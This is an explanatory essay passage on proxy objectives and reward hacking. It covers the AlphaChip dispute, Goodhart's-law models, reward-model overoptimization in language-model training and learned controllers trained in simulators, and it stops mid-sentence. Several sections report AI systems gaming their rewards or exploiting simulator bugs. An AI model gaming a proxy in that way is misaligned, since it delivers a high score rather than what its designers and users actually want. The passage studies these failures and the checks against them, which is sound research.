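Google's main evidence for AlphaChip is that the company uses it. Goldie and colleagues report that Google sent 10 AlphaChip layouts to manufacture in a 2020 generation of TPUs, its AI chips, then 15 in the next generation and 25 in the one after that. They also report that Google adopted seven for its Axion processor and that the chipmaker MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

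Google's researchers also describe a blind comparison from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final metrics, and a panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It produced the best layout most often, ahead of the human experts. The design was sensible because it compared final results instead of proxy costs. But the blocks are confidential, Google ran the test itself, and software licenses prevented it from publishing a full comparison.

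The first critics were a second group at Google, who claimed in a 2022 study that well-implemented simulated annealing outperformed AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues say that a Google committee declined to publish the study because the experiments did not support its conclusions. In a 2023 conference paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that annealing and human experts did better than Google's public code.

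In a 2024 article in *Communications of the ACM*, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov drew on both studies. He alleged, among other things, that the *Nature* paper involved cherry-picking, misreporting and probably leakage of test data into training. Goldie and colleagues deny all of this and say he offered no evidence. They also say he failed to disclose that he had co-written the 2022 study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The critics in academia have a stake too, since Kahng is the senior researcher behind RePlAce, one of the programs that AlphaChip claimed to beat.

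In September 2023, *Nature* attached a note to the paper saying it was investigating. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by the original authors. Goldie and colleagues regard this as vindication and quote a *Nature* editor who found "little that actually needs correcting". The addendum shows that the journal stood by the paper, but it is not an independent reproduction. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful independent reproduction in any journal or conference.

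The strongest technical objections from Google concerned how the critics had run AlphaChip. Their 2023 test left out pre-training, in which the agent practices on other chip blocks before it sees the one it has to lay out. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, by a version that had never seen a game. In Google's own experiment on Ariane, an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. They also complained of too little computing power, training that stopped too early, and outdated manufacturing processes. Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with these objections in mind:

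| | Google, 2021 | Critics, 2023 | Critics, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 blocks | None | Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 blocks |
| Processes that collect experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Manufacturing process | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

They also doubled the length of training. They kept to eight graphics processors because a later Google paper had recommended that setup, and they expected fewer processes collecting data to make training slower but no worse. On Google's public version of Ariane, their pre-trained AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 Google had published as a reference, which supports their choice.

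Simulated annealing did slightly better still, at 0.750. Across the nine combinations of design and process, it beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on proxy cost in six and on routed wirelength in seven. But AlphaChip had better total timing in most of them, so annealing's advantage on the proxy did not extend to everything designers care about. On the two larger designs, human layouts were generally better than AlphaChip's on the final metrics. Cheng and colleagues estimate that AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours on BlackParrot at 45 nanometers, while annealing used about 900.

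Pre-training helped, but less than Google had reported. On the three versions of Ariane, pre-trained agents took about as long to reach a good layout as agents trained from scratch. On an enlarged version with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained agent found a layout with a cost of 0.707. Annealing reached 0.693 in about a twentieth of the time.

On public designs, the evidence now favors the critics, but it does not rule out that AlphaChip works better inside Google. The TPU blocks differ from the public ones, and Goldie and colleagues now recommend a newer program for placing the standard cells. Cheng and colleagues left that program out of their main comparison because they wanted to test the original claims. Xue and colleagues also found that a genetic algorithm, another old search method, could compete with reinforcement-learning programs newer than AlphaChip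 when it used a better representation of the layout.

### Why a weak proxy did no harm

Neither side in the dispute reports a defective chip caused by an AlphaChip layout. This is less surprising than it might seem from the correlations, because no layout goes into production based on its proxy score alone.

First, the agent can only choose positions for a known list of macros inside a fixed area. Some of its layouts are still infeasible, and the training code penalizes these but does not rule them out. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, commercial software then applied a firmer limit, first by moving macros into legal positions and at the end by counting violations of the manufacturing rules. A layout with overlapping blocks cannot be made into a chip, however low its proxy cost.

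The same software also discards much of what the proxy was based on, because it removes all the standard cells and places them again individually, keeping only AlphaChip's macro positions. It can then repair some problems, for instance by adding buffers. When a layout is too poor to repair, the failure is usually obvious and wastes some hours of computing. Wang, Geng and colleagues found that some programs packed macros so closely that OpenROAD reported errors or could not find room for the cells.

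The most important protection is checking the layout before the chip is manufactured. Place-and-route software calculates wirelength, power and timing for the complete design, and engineers can compare the results with those for a layout from a person or another program. Goldie and colleagues write that they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip outperformed human experts on the metrics. Google adopted AlphaChip's layouts for individual blocks, so engineers could keep a human layout wherever it was better.

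With a check like this, a proxy only has to help produce a few candidates that include a good one, rather than identify the best layout. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip nine times from scratch on the 7-nanometer Ariane. The proxy costs were all between 0.934 and 0.965, a range of about 3%, but the total timing violation varied from −59.9 to −355.0 nanoseconds. An engineer who ran the full evaluation on all nine layouts could pick one with about a sixth of the worst one's violation. The proxy happened to rank the layouts fairly well by timing in this small sample, but it hardly did in the larger sample of 30, so skipping the evaluation would be unwise.

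The check also costs little compared with manufacturing a flawed chip. A layout is only a file until the factory receives it, so it affects no one while engineers test it. They can spend several hours on each of a few finalists, though they could not do so for each of 51,200 training layouts. An action that takes effect immediately would leave no time for such a test.

The check works partly because the agent does not train on its results. If engineers used the final timing figures as the reward, those figures would become a new proxy objective, though probably a much better one. A search might then find layouts that exploited errors in the timing software, and engineers would need another test to catch them. When Zhou and colleagues added heat to their placement objective, they used a fast learned model to estimate temperatures while the program was placing macros, and a separate simulator,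 HotSpot, to check the finished designs.

Place-and-route software calculates its figures before the chip exists, and a downstream check can only catch problems in what it measures. For example, minimizing wirelength tends to pull components together, which can concentrate heat. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, DREAMPlace, an established program that minimizes wirelength, had the best average wirelength estimate, but its finished designs had peak temperatures more than a degree higher than those from the program that took temperature into account. Engineers who checked only wirelength, power and timing would have missed the difference.

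## How much optimization a proxy can bear

AlphaChip's users could tolerate a weak proxy because they checked the finished layouts. Without such a check, the result depends on whether raising the proxy keeps raising the true goal. Several groups have studied this mathematically, and in their models a proxy's overall correlation with the goal is a poor guide to how hard it can safely be optimized. The size of the largest errors and which candidates have them matter more.

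The simplest model writes the proxy score as

M = G + ξ

where G is how well a candidate serves the true goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error, another name for the proxy gap. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use this form. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give the error the opposite sign when they introduce their model, but their theorems use the form above.

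### Choosing the best of n candidates

Suppose a program generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score M = G + ξ, where G and ξ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The correlation between M and G is then about 0.71. Since G and ξ contribute equally to M, a candidate with score M has an expected G of M/2.

The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average. M is more spread out by a factor of √2, so the best-scoring of 100 candidates has an average M of about 3.5 and an average G of about 1.8. With a million candidates, these averages rise to about 6.9 and 3.4. The gap between M and G also grows, from 1.8 to 3.4, but the extra search is still worthwhile because G increases. Selecting on G directly would give an average G of about 2.5 with 100 candidates and 4.9 with a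 million, so the error in M reduces the possible gain by about 29% in both cases.

Among the top 1% of candidates, the correlation between M and G drops to about 0.3 because their proxy scores are all close together. A weak correlation among top-scoring candidates, such as the one among AlphaChip's layouts with low proxy cost, therefore doesn't show that the search was useless.

### Errors with heavy tails

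Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as that size grows, so a few errors are enormous. A bug that gives one design in ten thousand a score that is far too high would have a similar effect.

The table below compares the normal error with a heavy-tailed error that has the same mean and variance (a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom). The goal is still standard normal and independent of the error, and its overall correlation with the proxy is still 0.71. The figures were calculated numerically.

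| Candidates compared | Winner's expected G, normal error | Winner's expected G, heavy-tailed error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

With the heavy-tailed error, searching a million candidates is hardly better than picking one at random, which would give an expected G of 0. The winner's proxy score is typically around 67, nearly all of it error. A candidate can score high because of a high G or a large error, but only about one candidate in a billion has a G above 6, while about one in a thousand has an error above 6. A test on 100 random candidates would show the correlation of 0.71 but would usually include no errors that large.

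Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results, assuming the error is independent of the goal. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal returns to its ordinary average as selection on the proxy gets stricter. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal rises without limit. They call the first case "catastrophic", although the result is only as bad as not optimizing.

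El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how strictly a user can safely select on a proxy. They consider a goal between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. By their rule of thumb, a user should select no more strictly than the top 49% if the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.9, or the top 14% if it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, their approximate formula implies that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until selection reaches about one in 50 billion.

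### Four outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possibilities into four cases, according to what happens as selection on M gets stricter:

| Case | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M stays correlated with G among the top candidates, and the expected goal approaches its maximum | The goal's tail is heavier than the error's |
| Benign | The correlation falls to 0, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum | Normal goal, normal error |
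| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Normal goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum | Largest errors on the worst candidates |

The labels vary between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a case "strong" whenever stricter selection makes the goal worse, so they would call the heavy-tailed example strong.

### Errors that depend on the goal

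It is often unrealistic to assume that a proxy's error is independent of the true objective, though doing so makes the mathematics easier. The CoastRunners boat, for example, scored well because it stayed in the lagoon, which also kept it from finishing the race.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption in two settings. In one, the goal and error are jointly normal but may be correlated with each other. The expected goal then rises in proportion to M, with this slope:

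(Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / Var(M)

Their theorem requires the goal to vary more than the error, which guarantees a positive slope. The best-of-n example does not quite meet this condition, because the two variances are equal, but its slope is still positive, at ½. The slope's numerator is the covariance between M and G, so for jointly normal variables, any proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal keeps helping at every level of selection.

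In their other setting, candidates with low G tend to have the largest errors. The goal averages 1 and cannot fall below 0. When selection keeps only candidates with M above a high threshold m, the expected goal is roughly (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and m = 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.001 if b is 4. The lighter tail lowers the expected goal more here, so checking how heavy the tail is would not be enough.

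Kwa and colleagues describe a failure in which every error is normal or zero. The goal, G, is standard normal, and the error has mean 0 and variance 4 if G lies between −1 and 1, but is exactly 0 otherwise. Extreme scores come almost entirely from candidates in that middle range, since only they have errors. As the score rises, the expected goal approaches a limit of 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which seems to be a slip, because the highest scores come mostly from candidates with G near 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit, even though the error averages 0 and has the same variance at every value of G.

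### Reward models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's judgments of a model's responses, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people want.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). As Kwa and colleagues summarize it, optimizing against small reward models eventually made the true result worse. A common precaution is to penalize the language model for moving too far from its original behavior. Training then maximizes

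expected reward − β × KL divergence

where KL divergence measures how much the new distribution of responses differs from the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting a model's KL divergence from its starting point can fail as a precaution if the reward is heavy-tailed. A model could behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce a response with an enormous, undeserved reward. Its average reward could then be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence stayed close to zero and its responses were, on average, no more useful than before.

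They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random or generated texts and a search for texts with unusually high rewards. The results mostly pointed to light tails. For one of the reward models, they considered a language model that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time. Doing so would have raised the language model's average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) from the original model. The same divergence would be enough to select the best one in about 600,000 of the original model's responses.

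If those tails really are light, heavy tails can't explain the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think a more likely cause is that errors and true quality are related, whereas their reassuring theorem assumes they are independent. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails, or that a better search would have found heavy tails in the open models.

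### Goals with missing parts

A proxy can also fail by leaving something out, as the Bristol waiting-time target left out follow-up appointments. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this with a robot that improves some attributes of the world by taking resources from other attributes. In one example, a system recommends online content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true goal is the sum of all four, but the proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. Because space and attention are limited, the sum of the squares of the four attributes cannot exceed 100.

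The table follows one possible path, assuming that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system treats the attributes within each pair equally:

| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True goal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first, because the system trades away diversity and well-being while both are plentiful. Past the halfway point, each further gain in revenue is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to get it.

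Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, whichever attributes the proxy includes, if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to produce such a loss. In the table, the second condition fails because of the floor at 0, so the true goal never falls below 14.1. The model also assumes that the attributes compete for something scarce, whereas training a chess program uses little that others need except computing time.

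*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends this model and finds conditions under which optimizing a proxy can still be catastrophic even when the proxy includes every attribute people care about.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze two remedies. In the first, the robot holds constant every attribute the proxy omits and values the rest correctly, so each gain in the proxy is also a gain in the true goal. This is hard to achieve because the list of omitted attributes is long and unknown. In the second, people regularly replace the proxy with one that covers whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with the updates.

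### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues, who devised the cleaning robot example, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that if the robot may choose any policy, including policies that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is constant. If the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies can exist.

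The robot's reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom was safe among fixed plans, but it is not safe if the robot can also randomize. Suppose the robot cleans all three rooms with probability 45% and otherwise does nothing. This policy scores 0.9 on average and is worth 1.35 to the owner. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, so switching to it raises the score but makes the owner worse off.

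Most of the learning systems described here use policies that assign probabilities to actions, so it is usually impossible to guarantee that a proxy is unhackable across all policies. A proxy is hackable if some change to the policy would raise its score and lower the true reward, but training may not make that change.

### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a safe objective must contain. They imagine an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a proxy reward, and compare its results with two baselines.

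The higher baseline is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with an untrained controller, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the best expected result from skillfully maximizing a reward that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. Marklund and colleagues expect this result to be far worse, because a very capable agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary objective. They define catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold chosen between these two levels.

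Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D / p

D measures how far the threshold is above the lower baseline, adjusted for the variation around that baseline. For each outcome, an agent trying to produce it has some chance of success, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these chances. If the threshold is 0.5 and the adjusted baseline is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The minimum, D/p, is then about 5 bits if p is ½, and 2.3 billion bits if p is one in a billion. D is divided by p because describing one safe outcome achieves little if the agent probably can't reach it, so the proxy has to cover many alternatives.

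Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for an agent that maintains a company's software could take terabytes, and that a designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Human preferences probably have more structure than either version assumes, which could reduce the information needed.

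Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents of limited capability. They add a penalty for moving away from the harmless baseline policies and reduce the optimization pressure. They prove that, for any information budget above zero, some proxy and some level of pressure give a better expected result than the higher baseline, provided some of the baseline policies turn out better than others. But the theorem doesn't identify the right level of pressure, guarantee a large gain, or apply to whatever proxy a designer already has.

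In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can find the breaking point for general-purpose AI in advance, because nobody can express the true goal mathematically. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization itself, for example by stopping training early to leave a safety margin. Their claim that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for such systems is less secure, because it extends theorems about particular distributions to errors that nobody has measured. In some closed settings, designers can avoid the problem by measuring the true goal during optimization, as OpenAI did by counting Dota 2 wins.

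### Which assumptions fail in a small closed world

Marklund and colleagues write about complex environments, so applying their assumptions to small closed worlds is an inference from their work. In chess, at least four assumptions fail:

- **Unrelated values.** A few rules determine the value of every finished game, so a designer doesn't have to describe each outcome separately.
- **Outcomes that are hard to reach.** All wins are equally good and can be treated as one group. A strong program can reach that group against most opponents, which makes p large and the required information small.
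- **A wide gap between the baselines.** A program that plays at random will usually lose to a competent opponent, and so will one that skillfully pursues an arbitrary pattern of pieces. Neither can do more harm than losing the game.
- **An objective fixed in advance.** Designers can run the program, see what it does and change the objective before anything depends on the result.

Chip floorplanning meets only some of these conditions. No short rule gives the exact value of a layout, but engineers can revise the objective between runs, before manufacturing begins. Giving a system more channels to the outside world weakens these protections. A chess program that can send messages to its opponent has new ways to win, and its designers cannot list all the effects of those messages.

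## Training in a simulator: fusion plasma, balloons and racing drones

Designers can watch a chess program play badly and correct it before anything depends on the result. They can do the same with a controller for a fusion device only if it makes its early mistakes in a simulator, but a controller that works in the simulator may fail on the machine.

An exact simulator reproduces the environment completely. A chess program has one because the rules are the environment. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes training in games as using "an exact replica of the testing conditions". An approximate simulator uses equations or past records that leave some things out. Without a simulator, a system has to learn from the real equipment or its operating records, as in data-center cooling.

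In a simulator, a crash wastes only computing time, so a system can practice far more than it could in reality. Kaufmann and colleagues' racing drone trained for 100 million steps in 50 minutes on one workstation. At 100 steps per second, those steps equal about 12 days of flying. The balloon company Loon trained its controller on tens of millions of simulated flight hours, while its real balloons flew almost two million hours in total.

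Designers can also start a simulation in situations that a system would rarely reach on its own. The drone's practice runs began at random gates on the course, with small disturbances, whereas standard AlphaZero training always begins from the opening position. Finally, designers can test the finished policy before anyone relies on it.

### Shaping plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken into charged particles. Physicists experiment with the plasma's shape because some shapes hold heat better, but instabilities can grow within milliseconds. Engineers usually build several controllers that work together, and they have to redesign a lot for each new shape.

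In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with a single neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network read about 90 magnetic and electrical sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times per second.

Its reward depended on how closely the plasma matched targets such as its electric current, position and outline. The training program scored each target from 0 to 1 according to the error, then combined the scores so that improving the worst one usually raised the reward most. One way to do this is to take the geometric mean, which is 0.43 for scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 increases the mean to 0.55, while raising a 0.9 to 1 increases it only to 0.45. The reward therefore increased little if the network perfected one target while neglecting another,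 but it did not cover goals outside the targets.

The simulator calculated how the coils' voltages would change the magnetic field and move the plasma. It used simple curves for the pressure and current inside the plasma, rather than calculating how heating and other sources of current would change them. To compensate, Degrave and colleagues randomized the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure and the concentration of its current at the start of each simulated run, using ranges from past experiments. The network never received these values, so it had to learn behavior that worked for all of them. The simulator also included noise and delays based on TCV's sensors.

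The team already knew that the simulator was inaccurate in some conditions. They penalized the network for approaching those conditions or ended the simulated run early, since it might otherwise have learned to exploit the errors. They also discouraged coil currents near zero, because TCV's power supplies sometimes got stuck there.

In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the network, which the team had not adjusted since training it in the simulator. In a basic test lasting about a second, the team aimed to keep the current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the plasma's outline within 2 centimeters. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimeters. The outline error is uncertain, because the software that infers the plasma's edge typically agrees with camera images only to within about a centimeter.

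One experiment used extra heating to test the effect of the simulator's main omission. Heating changes the plasma considerably, but the errors were only 2.6 kiloamperes and 1.4 centimeters, which suggests that randomizing the pressure had prepared the network well enough. In another experiment, the network held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second. Georgescu (2022), in *Machine learning helps control tokamak plasmas*, notes that traditional methods can also produce such configurations, so the main gain was that less design effort was needed.

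The network learned to stay within operating limits because breaking one in the simulator ended the run with a large penalty. This training makes violations less likely but does not rule them out. Degrave and colleagues say their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions (sudden losses of the plasma). They recommend a fallback controller or an automatic shutoff on any tokamak that cannot tolerate certain kinds of disruption.

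Researchers have since tried reinforcement learning on other tokamaks. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies it to high-performance experiments on DIII-D, a larger American device. *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses data from China's HL-3.

Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a controller for DIII-D on 120 plasma shapes from past experiments. They changed the target shape every quarter of a second and hid a random 30% of the magnetic sensors in each run. In the simulator, the controller had an average error of 2.01 centimeters on a shape it had not trained on. On the real device, they showed only qualitatively that it could follow changing shapes, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy it lost outside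 the simulator. They see an advantage in having one policy that can handle missing sensors without backup controllers, but a backup can also help with failures that, unlike missing sensors, nobody foresaw.

### Keeping a balloon over one place

Loon, a sister company of Google, used balloons in the stratosphere as floating cell towers. A Loon balloon could rise or descend but could not push itself sideways, so it had to find an altitude where the wind blew in a useful direction. Engineers had spent years refining StationSeeker, a program for finding that altitude.

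In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to do the same job. The network received the maximum reward whenever the balloon was within 50 kilometers of a chosen point on the ground.

This reward is a slightly imperfect proxy. A balloon 49 kilometers away earns as much as one directly overhead, but Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes that staying closer gives people more stable service. Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, give an example in which StationSeeker heads for the center and the wind pushes its balloon out of range, while the learned controller stays in range longer by keeping near the edge. The learned controller also saved power for the phone equipment by waiting, so giving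 up some closeness was probably worthwhile.

The simulator's main weakness was how it represented the wind. A balloon measures the wind only at its own location, and forecasts for other altitudes can be wrong. Loon's simulator started from historical weather data. According to Osprey's *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, the team added random noise to these data to cover the range of plausible winds. As on TCV, the controller had to learn to cope with many different conditions because the designers did not know which ones it would meet.

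In July 2019 Loon flew one balloon with a learned controller over Peru and another nearby with StationSeeker. The learned controller stayed closer to its target, but one pair of balloons is weak evidence. Loon then tested a newer version for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours over a part of the Pacific where StationSeeker was known to do very well. Candido, who was Loon's chief technology officer, reports that the learned controller kept its balloons in range more often and used less power.

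The learned controller still kept balloons within 50 kilometers of their target only 55.1% of the time, compared with 40.5% for StationSeeker, according to figures from the research paper quoted by the trade publication AI Business. Osprey points out that winds near the equator are unusually favorable for this task and that the system might do worse elsewhere. In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) object that researchers have often compared learned balloon controllers only with hand-written rules, and they study an alternative that uses a model of the balloon to plan ahead. The Loon results therefore show that reinforcement learning improved on StationSeeker, but not that it was the best available method.

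Loon soon moved learned controllers into normal service, and *How to Drive a Balloon* reports that they steered the company's fleet over Kenya. This required more than staying within 50 kilometers of a point. According to Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues (2021), in *Loon Library*, the research paper dealt only with simple station-keeping, while the controllers in service also avoided bad weather and restricted airspace. Loon had further protections outside the learned policy:

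- If a balloon seemed likely to drift into forbidden airspace, a separate controller took over and steered it to a safer position.
- Computers on the balloon prevented excess pressure. If they lost contact with the ground, they held the last altitude ordered, and after a set time, such as three hours, they began a descent.
- Flight engineers supervised the fleet around the clock and could override the automation.

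Even so, Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that marking a no-fly zone could not guarantee that balloons would avoid it, because wind forecasts were often poor. Loon could put a hard constraint on its commands to a balloon, but it could not control where the wind carried it.

### Racing a drone

Kaufmann and colleagues' drone system, Swift, flew a small quadcopter through seven gates on a 75-meter lap, using only its onboard camera and motion sensors. At each step, its reward was:

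progress + view of the next gate + smoothness of commands − crash penalty

Progress is how much closer the drone has come to the next gate since the previous step, so circling earns no progress reward, unlike in CoastRunners. The drone also earns a reward for keeping the gate in view, because seeing it helps the drone work out its position. A crash subtracts 5 points and ends the practice run.

The simulator modeled the propellers, air resistance, motors and battery in detail, but small errors matter to a drone flying at its physical limits. So the team flew an early version of the policy on the real track for about 50 seconds while an external camera system recorded the drone's exact position. They used these recordings to model the errors in the drone's estimates of its position and movement, and the differences between its real and simulated acceleration. They added both models to the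 simulator and continued training. A second round of corrections changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

Unlike Degrave and colleagues, Kaufmann and colleagues did not randomize the machine's physical properties. A version of randomization they tested for comparison could not complete a single lap in simulations with realistic aerodynamics or noisy sensing. Two other methods also failed, while Swift finished in every setting. Kaufmann and colleagues concede that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had used data from the real track. When they gave the other methods the same model of sensing errors, all of them improved, but only Swift completed the course reliably.

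Swift raced three human champions in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich. It won 15 of 25 races, and its best time for three laps was 17.465 seconds, about half a second faster than the best human time. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower.

Swift could not detect its opponent. It had trained alone, and its reward measured progress through the gates, not whether it was ahead. It pushed equally hard whether it was winning or losing, while the human pilots could slow down to protect a lead.

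### What a complete simulator has to include

Whether a simulator is complete depends on the task. Swift's simulator, with its corrections, was nearly complete for flying fast on an empty track. It was incomplete for racing, because it left out the other drone. Whether a simulator is complete for avoiding damage is a further question, and the answer depends on both the simulator and the reward:

| | Effect is in the simulator | Effect is missing from the simulator |
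|---|---|---|
| **Effect is in the reward** | Training can reduce it, as with Swift's collisions with gates | The penalty never applies during training |
| **Effect is not in the reward** | Designers can notice it before real use | Neither training nor simulated tests can reveal it |

When Degrave and colleagues trained the network to control only the plasma's position and current, it produced a less elongated shape, which removed the vertical instability. This worked well for the task as stated, but elongated plasmas generally hold heat better, so the same shape could be a poor choice in a power plant. Designers could see this change in the simulator and add a target for elongation.

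Heat landing on the vessel's wall is harder to deal with. Degrave and colleagues mention reducing this heat as a possible future target, but their simulator did not model how heat moves through the plasma. Suppose two controllers hold the plasma's outline and current equally well, but one concentrates the escaping heat on a small patch of wall. Their simulated runs could look identical, and both would get the same reward, so more training would not favor the safer controller. If concentrating the heat made the outline slightly easier to control, training would favor the more damaging one.

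The usual ways of improving a simulator might not help. Randomization varies only the quantities that designers thought to include. Corrections fitted to real data, like Swift's, can capture effects that nobody has identified, but only if those effects occur during data collection and show up in the measurements. Data from Swift's 50 seconds of solo flight could reveal an unexpected force on the drone, but not what would happen when another drone was in the way.

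To account for all the harm a system could do, a simulator would have to include everything the system could affect that people care about. For a chess program, that is just the board. For a physical machine the list is much longer, but designers can shorten it by limiting where the machine operates and what it can reach. Swift weighed less than a kilogram and flew inside a hangar, so leaving the opponent out of its simulator risked little more than a lost race and a broken drone. Loon's balloons crossed national borders and eventually came down, so the company needed protections that did not depend on its simulator. On a city street, Swift could earn the same reward while passing dangerously close to pedestrians. Its designers would have to add pedestrians to both the simulator and the reward, or keep the drone away from them with a safeguard outside the learned policy.

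## Simulator bugs that learning agents exploited, and why the damage stayed inside

Degrave and colleagues guarded in advance against simulator errors that their plasma controller might have exploited. Many other designers found such errors only after a program exploited them and scored suspiciously well. In the published cases, these exploits did almost no harm outside the simulator, for several reasons that would not all hold elsewhere.

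### Bugs, bad rewards and legitimate surprises

A simulator exploit is a behavior that scores well only because the simulator does something its builders did not intend. Other surprising behaviors would still score well if the simulator worked as intended. Such a behavior is a legitimate surprise if it serves the true goal; otherwise, the reward was badly chosen, as with the CoastRunners boat.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of all three. Its cases come from evolutionary search, which creates each generation of designs by randomly altering the best designs from the previous one.

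In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored some of them on how well they swam. Several reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts, which made errors in the simulator's arithmetic add up.

Sims scored other creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to keep moving. The flaw was in the reward, not the simulator, because a real tower also picks up speed as it topples. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

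The legitimate surprise came from a six-legged robot. Its designers wanted a collection of walking styles it could use if it was damaged, so they searched for the fastest style for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the search found a style in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

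### Energy from arithmetic errors

A physics simulator moves time forward in small steps. Sims first used the Euler method, which calculates velocities and forces at the start of each step and treats them as constant until the next. A weight on a frictionless spring shows what can go wrong. Its energy should never change, but each Euler step multiplies it by

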